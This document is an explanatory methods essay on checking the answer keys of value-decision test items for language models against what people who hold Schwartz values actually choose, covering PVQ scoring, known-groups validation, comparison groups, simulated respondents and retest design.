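# Validating value-decision test items against choices made by people who hold the value

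## Why a test item needs checking against people who hold the value

A value-decision item is a test question that describes a situation and offers two or more options, one of which the item's author believes expresses an everyday value such as kindness to friends, personal success, obedience to rules or respect for tradition. Researchers give these items to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether a model told or trained to hold a value also acts on it. Psychologists try new values questionnaires on people before they trust the scores. There is a good case for doing the same with items meant for models, because researchers need to know what kind people choose before they can use an item to tell whether a model acts as a kind person would.

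The following item is invented, and it serves as the running example from here on.

An invented item reads, "A close friend needs help moving house on Saturday, which is also your last free day before a job application is due. Do you help your friend or finish the application?"

The item tests benevolence, which here means care for the welfare of people one is close to. Its author marks "help" as the benevolent answer, and this marked answer is called the key.

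### A key is a prediction about people

The invented item's keyed answer, "help", is a prediction that people who hold benevolence will help when they face this choice. Holders of benevolence are people who give it high priority by some stated criterion. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the keyed answer doesn't follow from the question itself.

The prediction could easily be wrong. Holders might think that the friend can find someone else to carry the sofa, or that a good friend would not want them to miss the deadline. If most of them would finish the application, a model that answers as they do loses the point, while a model that picks whichever option contains the word "help" gains it. Running the model a thousand times instead of ten does not fix this, because the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the author.

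Wrong keys distort the total score. Suppose a test has 20 items and three of them have wrong keys. A model that chose what most holders of the value chose on every item would score 17 out of 20, or 85%. A model that matched the test author's picture of a benevolent person would score 100%, so a developer choosing between the two by score would pick the wrong one.

Developers have three main ways to steer a model, which means making it act on an assigned value. They can write the value into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. They can train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Or they can change its activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer, for instance by adding a fixed pattern associated with kind answers. A bad key makes the score unreliable in all three cases. It can also do harm in training, because a developer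 who uses keyed items as training examples teaches the model the item author's mistake.

### Schwartz's values

To test the prediction, a researcher needs a definition of the value and a way of finding people who hold it. Much of the work on language models takes both from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen and tested the division on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries.

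| Value | What a person who holds it wants | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
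| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of one's culture or religion | Undivided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

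The refined theory adds humility and face (protecting one's public image), two values that lie between older ones. The finer division can matter to someone writing an item. For example, the invented item seems to be about caring, but if the holder had already promised to help, it would be at least as much about dependability.

The order of the table's rows is part of the theory. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with universalism next to self-direction, so the last row is also next to the first. One action can serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Achievement and power are opposite benevolence and universalism; self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz reports this basic structure in samples from 67 nations. He gives the example that seeking success for oneself is likely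 to obstruct helping others who need it, which is roughly the conflict in the invented item.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes a circular continuum in which each value blends into the next, so researchers can divide it into four broad groups, ten values or nineteen, whichever is most convenient.

### The PVQ, and why researchers subtract a person's own mean

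The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values without naming them. Each question describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". In the 21-question version, which the European Social Survey adopted in 2002, two portraits measure benevolence. One describes somebody who wants to help the people around them and care for their well-being, and the other describes somebody loyal to friends and devoted to those close to them. Two longer versions have 40 and 57 questions, and the 57-question version is a revision that covers all nineteen values. The longer versions measure each value more consistently. Schwartz gives an average reliability for the ten values of .57 for the 21-question version, .64 for the 40-question version and .77 for the revised one,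 where 1 would mean that the questions for a value agree perfectly.

Some people answer "like me" to nearly every PVQ portrait and others rarely do, so a high raw rating for benevolence may reflect a habit of giving high ratings. Schwartz therefore looks at the relative importance of each value, because he holds that trade-offs between values influence behaviour. GESIS, a German social-science institute that publishes documentation for survey scales, describes the usual procedure. The researcher codes the answers from 1 to 6, with 6 for "very much like me", averages the answers for each value, and subtracts the person's mean over all 21 questions. The resulting scores form a value profile, which shows which values the person ranks above or below their own average.

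Two invented respondents show the effect.

| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the two benevolence portraits | 5 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| Raw benevolence score | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Raw achievement score | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean of all 21 answers | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Benevolence after subtraction | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Achievement after subtraction | +1.0 | −1.0 |

On the raw scores, A looks more benevolent than B. After the subtraction, B scores higher on benevolence, and A scores higher on achievement than on benevolence. If the theory is right, B is more likely than A to spend Saturday carrying boxes.

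Real data strengthen the case for subtraction. Across 29 countries in the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, GESIS reports an average raw score for benevolence of 4.96, so a raw score of 5 ("like me") is about average. After subtraction, the average was +0.64, which puts B above average and A slightly below. But subtraction also gives somebody who cares intensely about everything a score near zero on every value, and it is debatable whether such a person fails to "hold" benevolence or holds it along with many other values.

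Some researchers have given the PVQ directly to models. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-question version to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek gave low ratings to the portraits of power and achievement, explaining in its written answers that an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. A rating given for that reason reveals little about which way the model would lean when a user has to choose between a friend and a career. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the standard questionnaires are probably in the models' training data, so a model may be repeating answers it has seen. Both problems are reasons to use concrete decisions instead. But a newly written decision hasn't been tested on people as the PVQ has, so its answer key needs to be set with care.

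### Recognising a value and choosing by it

An item's author first works out the key by reasoning. For example, benevolence concerns the welfare of people one is close to, so a benevolent person would help a close friend. This reasoning is quick and often right, but it can go wrong in ways that the item's wording does not reveal. Schwartz gives an example from political surveys. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short set of questions that asks people to choose among goals for their country. Choosing "giving the people more say in important government decisions" counts toward a post-materialist outlook, one that puts self-expression ahead of economic and physical security. Schwartz compared the answers with people's measured values in eleven samples from seven countries, and in most of them, people who favored this goal did tend to value independence and tolerance. In the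 Israeli data, the people who endorsed it most strongly were those who put conformity, security and tradition first. Schwartz suggests that conservative groups detested the policies of the government at the time and felt ignored. If so, Inglehart's reasoning was sound in general, but the political situation in Israel reversed which people favored the goal.

An author can get a second opinion from annotators, who read each option and name the value they see in it. If nine out of ten annotators see benevolence in "help", others share the author's reading. This is evidence of what the option means to readers, but it doesn't show whether people who hold that value would choose it. The only direct way to find out is to measure people's values, give them the choice and count what they choose.

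Annotators' agreement does not show how many people who hold the value would choose to help. This is mainly because an annotator can recognize helping as benevolent without giving anything up, while a holder who helps has to give up the application. The questionnaire's benevolence portraits also describe helping without any sacrifice, so a person can call both of them "very much like me" and still stay at home on Saturday to finish the application.

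An experiment described in Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* shows how much a rival value can matter. Schwartz measured the values of 90 participants, who then each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice gave the partner the most, at a small sacrifice to oneself. Schwartz split the participants at the midpoint on benevolence and again on power, making four groups. Among those high in benevolence and low in power, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including the group high in both values, between 35% and 43% did. Almost any annotator would presumably have labelled the cooperative choice benevolent, but a prediction based on that label would have been wrong for most people high in both values. With 90 people in four groups, the percentages are imprecise, but a gap of more than forty points is hard to attribute to chance.

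Recognition and choice can also differ in other ways. People may pick the key because of a different value. Schwartz points out that benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate, the first out of inner conviction and the second to avoid unpleasant consequences, so some people will help with the move because they are too uncomfortable to refuse. The unkeyed option may also serve benevolence. A parent who needs the job to support two children has a benevolent reason to finish the application, and holders may disagree about which claim comes first. Annotators may also rely on a stereotype of a kind person. Han and colleagues use such stereotyping to explain their finding that people's own answers supported no more than a tenth of the value labels sampled from each of two published datasets.

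### Construct validity and known groups

A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of some attribute that no single observation defines. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) did much to popularize the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They describe a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. It carries statements that people who have the attribute "will, in situation X, act in manner Y (with a stated probability)". The invented item has a situation (the Saturday before the deadline) and an act (helping), but its author has not stated a probability. Readers can tell from the key that holders are expected to help, but not whether that means 95% of them or 55%.

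Known-groups validation is one way to gather the missing evidence. The researcher checks whether groups known to differ on a trait also differ on the test in the predicted direction. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which church members and people who did not attend scored differently. If the two groups had scored alike, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt. Cronbach and Meehl also expected the groups to overlap, and considered a test suspect if it sorted them almost without error. Value-decision items should show similar overlap, because some people who hold benevolence will finish the application and some who care little for benevolence will help. An item that separated the two groups perfectly would probably be a PVQ question presented as a decision.

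The groups are holders of the value and a comparison group of people who answer the same items but do not give the value high priority. The comparison group is easy to forget because the key covers only holders. Suppose, with invented figures, that 85% of holders and 84% of the comparison group choose to help. The key then predicts holders' choices well, but the item is useless as a test of benevolence because a model that helps is behaving like people in both groups. If 50% of the comparison group helped, the model's choice would provide some information.

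When the expected gap fails to appear, the item is the first thing to check, but the fault may lie elsewhere. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that ought to agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the attribute behind them both. For the invented item, the fault could lie in the wording of the Saturday dilemma, the PVQ scores used to pick out the holders, or the assumption that benevolence covers help with a house move. Trying many items on the same people helps to tell these apart. If nineteen of twenty items separate the groups, the remaining one is probably at fault, but if all twenty fail, the researcher should look again at how the holders were chosen.

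## Choosing the people who count as holders, and whom to compare them with

Almost everyone says they hold benevolence as a value. If everyone who says so counts as a holder, there is almost nobody to compare them with when testing the invented item.

### What "high priority" has to mean

Parents teach benevolence, friends expect it, and it is easy for people to say on a questionnaire that they care about their friends. In the European survey data, the average rating of the benevolence portraits was close to 5 ("like me"). A researcher who counted everyone at 5 or above as a holder would probably include half the population or more, and some of the people excluded would be those who give low ratings to everything.

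So a holder has to be someone who ranks benevolence high relative to their other values. Even with this definition, a sample can be lopsided. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave the 21-question PVQ to 121 people in the United States and Britain, and 107 of them ranked concern for others (benevolence and universalism) above self-enhancement (achievement and power). At that rate, a researcher would have to screen at least 860 people to find 100 with the opposite priority.

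The value on the other side of the dilemma matters most in the ranking. Park and colleagues used a situation much like the invented item, in which a person can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. They compared each participant's benevolence and achievement scores and took the higher one to show which option that person's values favored. The person's overall mean doesn't affect this comparison, because subtracting it from both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged.

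But the gap can be very small. For about a third of the participants, the gap between the competing values averaged less than 1.04 points across the eight dilemmas. In the 21-question version, each value's score rests on only two or three answers, so one changed answer can move a benevolence score by half a point. It is safer to require both a minimum gap, say one point, and a benevolence score in the top third or quarter of the sample. The second requirement excludes people who rank benevolence first only because they care little about anything else.

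Park and colleagues used the scores to tailor AI advisors to each participant, and explicitly did not treat the scores as predictions of what people would do. The key of a value-decision item is a prediction of that kind.

### Four ways to find holders

**A questionnaire score** is the easiest criterion to apply, and the only one of the four that also measures the rival values. The researcher can set a cut-off or use the whole range of scores, which avoids having to decide who is a holder. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) describes a study that used the whole range. People completed the 40-question PVQ and then a 120-item scenario questionnaire, and the researchers correlated their ten value scores with how often they picked the option for each value.

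Using the whole range of scores keeps more information than dividing people at a cut-off. A cut-off can put two people with almost identical scores in different groups, and if scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the midpoint shrinks a correlation by about a fifth. But a correlation does not show which answer most holders choose. If 45% of the most benevolent quarter would help with the move and 10% of the least benevolent quarter would, benevolence predicts helping quite well, yet most holders reject the keyed answer. It therefore makes sense to recruit across the whole range and also report the percentage of the top group who choose the keyed answer.

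A questionnaire measures how people see themselves, so it misses holders who are modest or misread the questions. The comparison also becomes circular when a portrait and an item describe the same act. One benevolence portrait describes someone who wants to help the people around them, and the invented item offers a chance to help a friend, so somebody who answers "like me" and then "help" may have answered one question twice. A person who has just claimed to be helpful may also choose "help" to be consistent, which is a reason to leave some days between the questionnaire and the items. The researcher can also rescore the holders without the closest portrait and check whether the result holds. This works better with the 57-question version, which has six benevolence questions, than with the 21-question version, which has two.

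**Avowed commitment or membership** suits values that have institutions. A researcher studying tradition can recruit in a congregation, as in the church example that Cronbach and Meehl cite. Benevolence has no direct equivalent, though a carers' association or a group of hospital visitors comes close. Membership shows a lasting commitment that other people know about. But recruiting by membership misses people who hold the value without joining a group, and it includes people who joined to please a spouse or make friends. It also makes the validation circular when the item concerns the group's own practice. If regular churchgoers choose a religious festival over a weekend away, their choice only confirms the religious practice they were selected for.

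**A record of past sacrifices** makes up for the questionnaire's main weakness, which is that answering it requires no sacrifice. Somebody who has spent three years looking after a sick brother has shown what they will give up. But selecting people by such records favors those who had the time, money or health to make a visible sacrifice, and many sacrifices for family and friends leave no record. The conduct also has to fit the value. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is better evidence of universalism than of benevolence. Recruiting people who have often helped friends move and then giving them the invented item would be circular, because a habit of helping with moves would explain the result as well as benevolence does.

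**Nomination by others** means asking friends, relatives or colleagues who among them cares most for the people around them. The nominators have watched the person over time, and the person cannot flatter themselves. But nominators tend to see someone in only one setting, so a devoted father may strike his colleagues as cold, and likeable people will presumably get more nominations than they deserve. The request can also be worded too much like the test item, as with "Who would give up a free Saturday for you?", which is nearly the same as the invented item.

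The criterion for selecting holders will inevitably resemble the test items somewhat, since both are meant to concern the same value. The resemblance becomes a problem when both also involve the same act. A questionnaire is the practical way to screen people for most purposes, but it is worth also selecting a smaller group by nomination or conduct and giving them the same items. If both groups choose the keyed answer at similar rates, the result does not depend on how people describe themselves.

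### Errors in people's own profiles

Value profiles contain mistakes, and some people will acknowledge mistakes in their own. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion over several weeks and completed the 57-question PVQ. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questions as it inferred the person would. In an interview, participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, and chose the one that described them better. Fifteen chose the chart based on their own answers, and five chose the model's.

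Some of the explanations are familiar from other surveys. One participant who preferred the model's chart said she had misread some of the questions. Another thought Koreans like herself tend to pick answers in the middle, and said she might be more opinionated a second time. A third, who had preferred his own chart, suggested that people answer questionnaires in ways that make them feel better.

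The study shows that a few people, when shown their own PVQ profile and the model's, do not recognize their own as the better one. It does not show that a quarter of PVQ profiles are bad. The participants were a convenience sample in their twenties, and the model also made errors. It treated a cheap kebab as evidence that one man did not care about wealth. It gave another man a low score for national security because the subject had never come up, and he partly accepted this even though he had rated it highly. Yun and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can lead people to give up their own views, and some participants admitted errors only after reading the model's reasoning.

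Mistakes of this kind weaken the apparent link between value and choice. Nicewander describes the standard correction, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman. If the measurement errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose that benevolence truly correlates .40 with helping and that people's answers to the item contain no error. With the 21-question PVQ, whose average reliability is .57, the researcher would observe a correlation of about .30. With the revised 57-question version, whose average reliability is .77, the observed correlation would be about .35.

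The same thing happens to groups. Suppose 80% of true holders would help and 50% of everyone else would, a gap of 30 points. If only 80% of the people labelled holders are true holders, and 20% of the comparison group are holders the questionnaire missed, the observed rates are 74% and 56%, and the gap falls to 18 points. The observed gap equals the true gap times the difference between the two groups' shares of true holders, here 80% minus 20%, or 0.6.

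A researcher who can estimate those shares can divide 18 by 0.6 to recover 30. Mixed-group validation is based on this idea. Jewsbury and Bowden (2014) examine it as an alternative to known-groups validation because it does not need a perfect criterion, and they conclude that it has a wider margin of error. In the example, dividing by 0.6 also widens the margin from 12 points either way to 20, even if the shares are known exactly.

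Neither correction helps with self-flattery. Someone who wants to look kind will rate the benevolence portraits highly and also claim that they would help with the move. This makes the item look more valid than it is, which is another reason to find some holders through other people or through their own conduct.

### Whom to compare them with

Holders can be compared with a random sample of non-holders or with people who hold the opposing value, in this case achievement. The second comparison gives a bigger difference and so a more impressive result. In the invented figures below, a third of the population holds benevolence, a third holds achievement and a third favors neither.

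| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of benevolence who choose the key | 80% | 66% |
| People who favor neither value | 66% | 66% |
| Holders of achievement | 40% | 40% |
| Gap between holders of benevolence and holders of achievement | 40 points | 26 points |
| Gap between holders of benevolence and random non-holders | 27 points | 13 points |

For Item X, comparing holders with their opposites inflates the gap from 27 points to 40. This matters when the item is used to test a language model, because the developer usually wants to know whether steering has made the model more benevolent than an ordinary respondent, not more benevolent than a careerist.

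Item Y is worse than its gaps suggest. Holders of benevolence choose the key exactly as often as people who favor neither value, so the whole difference comes from the achievement group, and the item detects ambition rather than benevolence. Comparing only opposites would hide this problem completely, and using a random comparison group would partly hide it, since half of that group are holders of achievement. The problem is visible only in the middle row. A researcher who can afford to recruit all three groups should therefore do so and report them separately.

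Hattie and Cooksey (1984) describe a more general version of this method in *Procedures for Assessing the Validities of Tests Using the "Known-Groups" Method*. The researcher picks several groups, uses theory to predict each group's average score before giving the test, and then compares the actual averages with the predictions. For a 20-item test of benevolence, the researcher might predict that long-term family carers will average 16 keyed answers, hospital visitors 14, a random sample of adults 11, and people who rank achievement first 8.

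Predicting the order of four groups is harder to do by luck than predicting the order of two. If the items measured nothing, two groups would still come out in the predicted order half the time, but four would do so only once in 24 times. Predicting points as well as order guards against accepting a test that puts the groups in the right order but barely separates them, as it would if they averaged 12.3, 12.2, 12.1 and 12.0.

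### When the groups differ in other ways

Known-groups validation has drawn a serious objection in medical education, where researchers often give a test of skill to staff physicians and trainees and count the physicians' higher scores in the test's favor. Critics reply that the two groups differ in too many ways for this result to mean much. Physicians are older, for example, so a count of grey hairs would also separate the groups. In the critics' view, finding a difference adds little support for the test, although failing to find one would count against it.

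The objection applies fully to values. Holders of benevolence may be older or more religious than the comparison group, or have different politics. Any of these differences could affect whether someone gives up a Saturday to carry boxes. Age could make holders less likely to choose the keyed answer, since older people tend to have more back problems.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by creating the groups themselves. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a known-groups check in which some people read about a car that handled traffic carefully during a left turn, and others read about one that took risks. Their ratings of how far values showed in the car's behavior differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. If people are assigned to the groups at random, age and religion should balance out. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to hold a value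 such as benevolence, so a test of value-decision items has to rely on weaker remedies.

Researchers can match each holder with a comparison person of the same age, sex and religion, or adjust for these covariates statistically. Suppose that 70% of religious people and 50% of non-religious people would help, whether or not they hold benevolence. If 80% of the holders and 30% of the comparison group are religious, then 66% of the holders would help, against 56% of the comparison group. This ten-point gap comes entirely from the difference in religion, so it isn't evidence for the item, and it disappears when the researcher compares only the religious people in each group.

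Matching and adjustment account only for measured traits, and they can also remove too much. Age is a safe covariate because people's values don't affect it. Religion and politics are less safe, since people choose them partly because of their values. If benevolent people join a church and the church then involves them in helping others, adjusting for religion removes part of benevolence's effect. For tradition, which includes keeping religious customs, adjusting for religion would remove much of the value itself. Studies should therefore report the gap between holders and the comparison group both with and without these adjustments, and explain any large change between the two.

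Graded predictions like Hattie and Cooksey's, which say what order several groups will score in, are weaker evidence when something other than the value would produce the same order. Medical students, junior doctors and senior physicians also differ in age, so a test that measured only age would rank them as predicted. The prediction becomes informative when the value and the rival explanation would put the groups in different orders. If young hospital visitors choose the keyed answer more often than older adults who rank achievement first, greater age cannot explain the difference.

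The remaining check is whether other values predict the choice. On Schwartz's circle, benevolence should make people more likely to help with the move and achievement less likely, while security and stimulation, which lie off to the sides, should matter little. If security predicts helping as strongly as benevolence does, the item is probably measuring something else, such as a wish to give respectable answers. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (Lim, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly what to expect from good questions. Among 76 people, the PVQ's own questions correlated .605 on average with the score for their own value and .169 with the scores for other values, ignoring signs. The first figure is probably inflated, because Lim and colleagues include each question in the score it is compared with. A concrete dilemma will have a lower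 correlation with its own value, but it should still be clearly higher than its correlations with unrelated values.

These checks don't fully answer the objection, although a gap that survives all of them is much harder to explain away. If 85% of holders would help with the move, that is still true of them even if religion explains it, and a developer who wants a model to choose as such people do can use that figure. But if religion does explain it, that would undermine the further claim that choosing "help" is a sign of benevolence.

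### Whether simulated holders can stand in for people

Recruiting these groups is slow and expensive, and Lim and colleagues built a method that has a language model play the holders instead. Their prompt began "I highly value", followed by the value and its definition, then added a short persona and a "mediator", their term for a fact about the person that might lead somebody with the value to answer differently. For example, an extravert who already has plenty of friends may not care for parties. The model answered new survey questions as 500 such people. Lim and colleagues kept the questions whose answers correlated best with the simulated people's answers to the official questionnaire, then tested those questions on real respondents.

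For Schwartz's values, this is how well the selected questions correlated with real people's value scores.

| How Lim and colleagues chose the questions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| At random | .258 |
| A language model rated the questions directly | .332 |
| Simulated people without mediators | .333 |
| Simulated people with the best mediators | .347 |
| Best possible choice, using the human answers | .432 |

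The method clearly beats chance, but it does barely better than asking a model which questions look good and falls well short of what was achievable with the human answers. The questions were ordinary survey statements, each about one value, so the results do not show how well the method would work on choices between two values.

A deeper problem is that every simulated person in the main experiment highly values the trait. Without a comparison group, the simulation cannot show whether holders answer differently from anyone else. When Lim and colleagues tried other mixtures, simulated people who all opposed the value selected questions almost as well (.336), and an even mixture of holders and opponents did about as well as the original group (.349). If it hardly matters whether the simulated people hold or reject the value, they do not serve the purpose that holders serve in a known-groups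 check.

Simulating holders is also circular when the items are meant for language models, because a model prompted with "I highly value benevolence" is itself a steered model of the kind being tested. If models share a stereotype that kind people always help, the simulated holders will choose "help", the researcher will count the key as confirmed, and the next steered model will score full marks, without anyone learning how kind people actually choose. A model used as a judge raises the same worry. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) includes a prompt that has GPT-4o compare a response with "someone who strongly holds" the value, a comparison based on what GPT-4o learned in training and not on a real holder's response.

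Lim and colleagues recommend that people inspect new questions before release, and they see simulation as a way to narrow a large pool at the start. For value-decision items, the mediators may be the most useful part of the method. A model can quickly list reasons why a benevolent person would finish the application, such as a bad back, children to support or a friend who already has four helpers. The item's author can then revise it to rule out some of those reasons before paying real people to answer it.

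## Asking holders what they would choose

Once a researcher has recruited holders of benevolence and a comparison group, they can ask both groups at least four questions about the Saturday dilemma. The same person can answer each question differently. The table gives the answers of an invented holder, Ruth, and the kind of claim about a language model that each answer could support.

| Question | Ruth's answer | What it helps to show about a model |
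|---|---|---|
| What would you do? | "Help. I've never managed to say no to her." | Whether the model chooses as holders say they would |
| What should a person do here? | "Finish the application. The friend can ask somebody else." | Whether the model's advice matches holders' judgment |
| What does benevolence require here? | "Helping the friend." | Whether the model can tell what the value calls for |
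| How similar is this response to your own thoughts? | 4 out of 6 for a response that chooses helping, 5 for one that chooses the application | Whether the model's wording resembles holders' thinking |

The question that tests the key is "What would you do?" The "should" question suits a model that gives advice, since Ruth might well tell a colleague to stay home and then spend her own Saturday carrying boxes. Asking what benevolence requires repeats the annotators' task with different people and reveals what the study is about. The similarity question has the same format as the PVQ and, like the PVQ, doesn't make Ruth give anything up, because she can find both responses fairly similar to her own thoughts.

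The difference between "would" and "should" matters particularly for benevolence. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) had 240 people respond to 24 dilemmas, either by judging whether an action was acceptable or by saying whether they would do it. How close respondents were to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, so a researcher who asks only for judgments may miss much of its effect.

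Whether two groups differ can depend on which question they are asked. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered questions about what they would do in ten moral dilemmas and what they judged acceptable. Those with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers (sacrificing someone for a greater benefit) about what they would do. The traits did not predict what students judged acceptable, so a known-groups check based on those judgments would have found no difference.

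When asked what they would do, people who want to make a good impression may instead say what they think they should do. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* describes an experiment in which 2,184 applicants to a medical college took the same test. Some were asked to identify the right response, and others were asked what they would tend to do. The instruction had mattered in earlier studies where participants had little at stake, but it made no meaningful difference among these applicants. Holders should therefore answer anonymously and know that their pay does not depend on which option they choose.

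### Collecting the answers

Before anyone answers, the item's author should record the keyed answer and the share of each group expected to choose it, in a dated file that nobody can edit later. This supplies the "stated probability" that Cronbach and Meehl ask for. Without this record, an author who learns that 60% of holders would finish the application can easily persuade himself that finishing it was the benevolent answer all along.

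Holders should read the same wording as the model, because small changes can alter the answers. *Moral judgment reloaded* cites an experiment in which people judged moral transgressions more severely when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy". If the model has to reply with one letter, holders should also have to pick one option, and if holders may answer "it depends", the model should be allowed to as well. However, holders should not see any line in the prompt that assigns the value to the model, since they are supposed to hold it already.

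The value's name should not appear anywhere else either, including in the study's title. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing language models, and explained afterwards that it measured changes in value priorities. A researcher testing the invented item could describe the study as one about everyday decisions. Mixing in items about other values also helps, because twenty consecutive items about being kind to a friend would make the purpose obvious.

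Half the respondents should see "help your friend" first and half should see "finish the application" first, and the model should get both versions. The order of the items should also vary from person to person, because a holder who has just given up three hypothetical weekends to help friends may be less willing to help a fourth.

Attention checks, such as a question that tells people which option to select, identify respondents who aren't reading. If 85% of attentive holders would help but a tenth of all holders click at random, the keyed rate (the share of a group that chooses the key) drops to 81.5%. Random clicking pulls both groups' keyed rates toward 50%, which narrows the gap between them. The researcher should set the exclusion rule in advance, for the same reason the key should be set in advance.

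Some respondents may also ask a chatbot for the answer, and the study would then be validating one model's answers against another's. Rahman and colleagues disabled pasting in the box where participants wrote their advice. This is worth copying if the study asks people to explain their choices, though it can't stop someone from asking a chatbot which option to click.

### Repeating some of the items

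The researcher gives people some of the items twice and measures retest agreement, the share who choose the same option both times. This shows whether an 80% keyed rate comes from 80 people in 100 who would always help and 20 who never would, or from 100 people who are each inclined to help but might answer differently on another day.

In the first case retest agreement is 100%. In the second, if each person has an 80% chance of choosing "help" on each occasion, 64% choose it twice and 4% choose the application twice, which makes 68%. For a keyed rate *k*, the agreement to expect when everyone has the same chance of choosing the key each time is

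*k*² + (1 − *k*)².

The observed figure means little without this baseline. On an item with an 80% keyed rate, the baseline is 68%, so 90% agreement is 22 points above it out of a possible 32, or about 69% of the way to perfect agreement. On an item that splits people evenly, the baseline is only 50%, and 90% agreement is 80% of the way. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, makes the same kind of correction.

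Swapping the order of the options the second time exposes people who always click the first one, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent. People who see an item again after ten minutes may remember their answer and repeat it, while after six months some of them will have a new job or a health problem. An interval of a week or two is a reasonable compromise, and repeating five items out of twenty keeps the second session short.

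People must also read the repeated item as the same Saturday, not another one. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study by the psychologist Dries Bostyn and his colleagues, participants chose whether two people or one other person would receive a painful electric shock, watched the shocks, and then faced the choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn writes that the researchers could not predict the second decision from the first. Two-thirds agreement is close to the baseline for an item on which four-fifths of people choose the same option. These participants had a good reason to switch, because some people had already been shocked in the first round. A questionnaire should prevent most of this switching if it asks people to treat each question as if nothing had happened before.

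Retest agreement also limits how closely any model can match individual holders, which matters when scoring a steered model.

### Whether the values questionnaire should come first

Published tests differ on whether people complete the values questionnaire before or after the items. Either order can make the items look better than they are, by making the value scores and the choices agree more closely than they would if people had answered them separately. Answering the questionnaire first may put benevolence on people's minds and tempt them to choose consistently with their answers. If the items come first, someone who has just chosen the application may conclude that they are less devoted to their friends than they thought, and rate the portraits accordingly.

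Rahman and colleagues' experiment, published in September 2026, suggests that people's answers to a questionnaire about guiding principles are not hard to disturb. In each of three rounds, 200 adults in the United States read a real dilemma, wrote advice to the person facing it and answered a different third of the 57-question PVQ. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-generated summary of the considerations.

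Rahman and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) relative to social ones (conservation and self-transcendence, which includes benevolence). Compared with the people who read the summary, those who talked to a model shifted toward personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on the PVQ's six-point scale. The shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third round, which involved no AI, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08.

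Most of the movement came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the comparison group. A half-point rise in achievement would disqualify some holders. If someone rated benevolence 1.3 points above achievement, the gap would shrink to 0.8, below a minimum gap of one point.

The experiment shows that a short task can change measured priorities, but not that reading dilemmas does. Every questionnaire followed a dilemma, so there was no baseline score for comparison. The people who read the summary drifted slightly toward personal values over the three rounds, which might be due to the dilemmas or to answering the questionnaire repeatedly. A conversation of several minutes is also a stronger influence than two sentences about a house move.

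Such effects can last longer than a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values and had small to medium effects. The effect of one 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen benevolence was still detectable four weeks later. Those experiments pushed people toward particular values much harder than a PVQ does.

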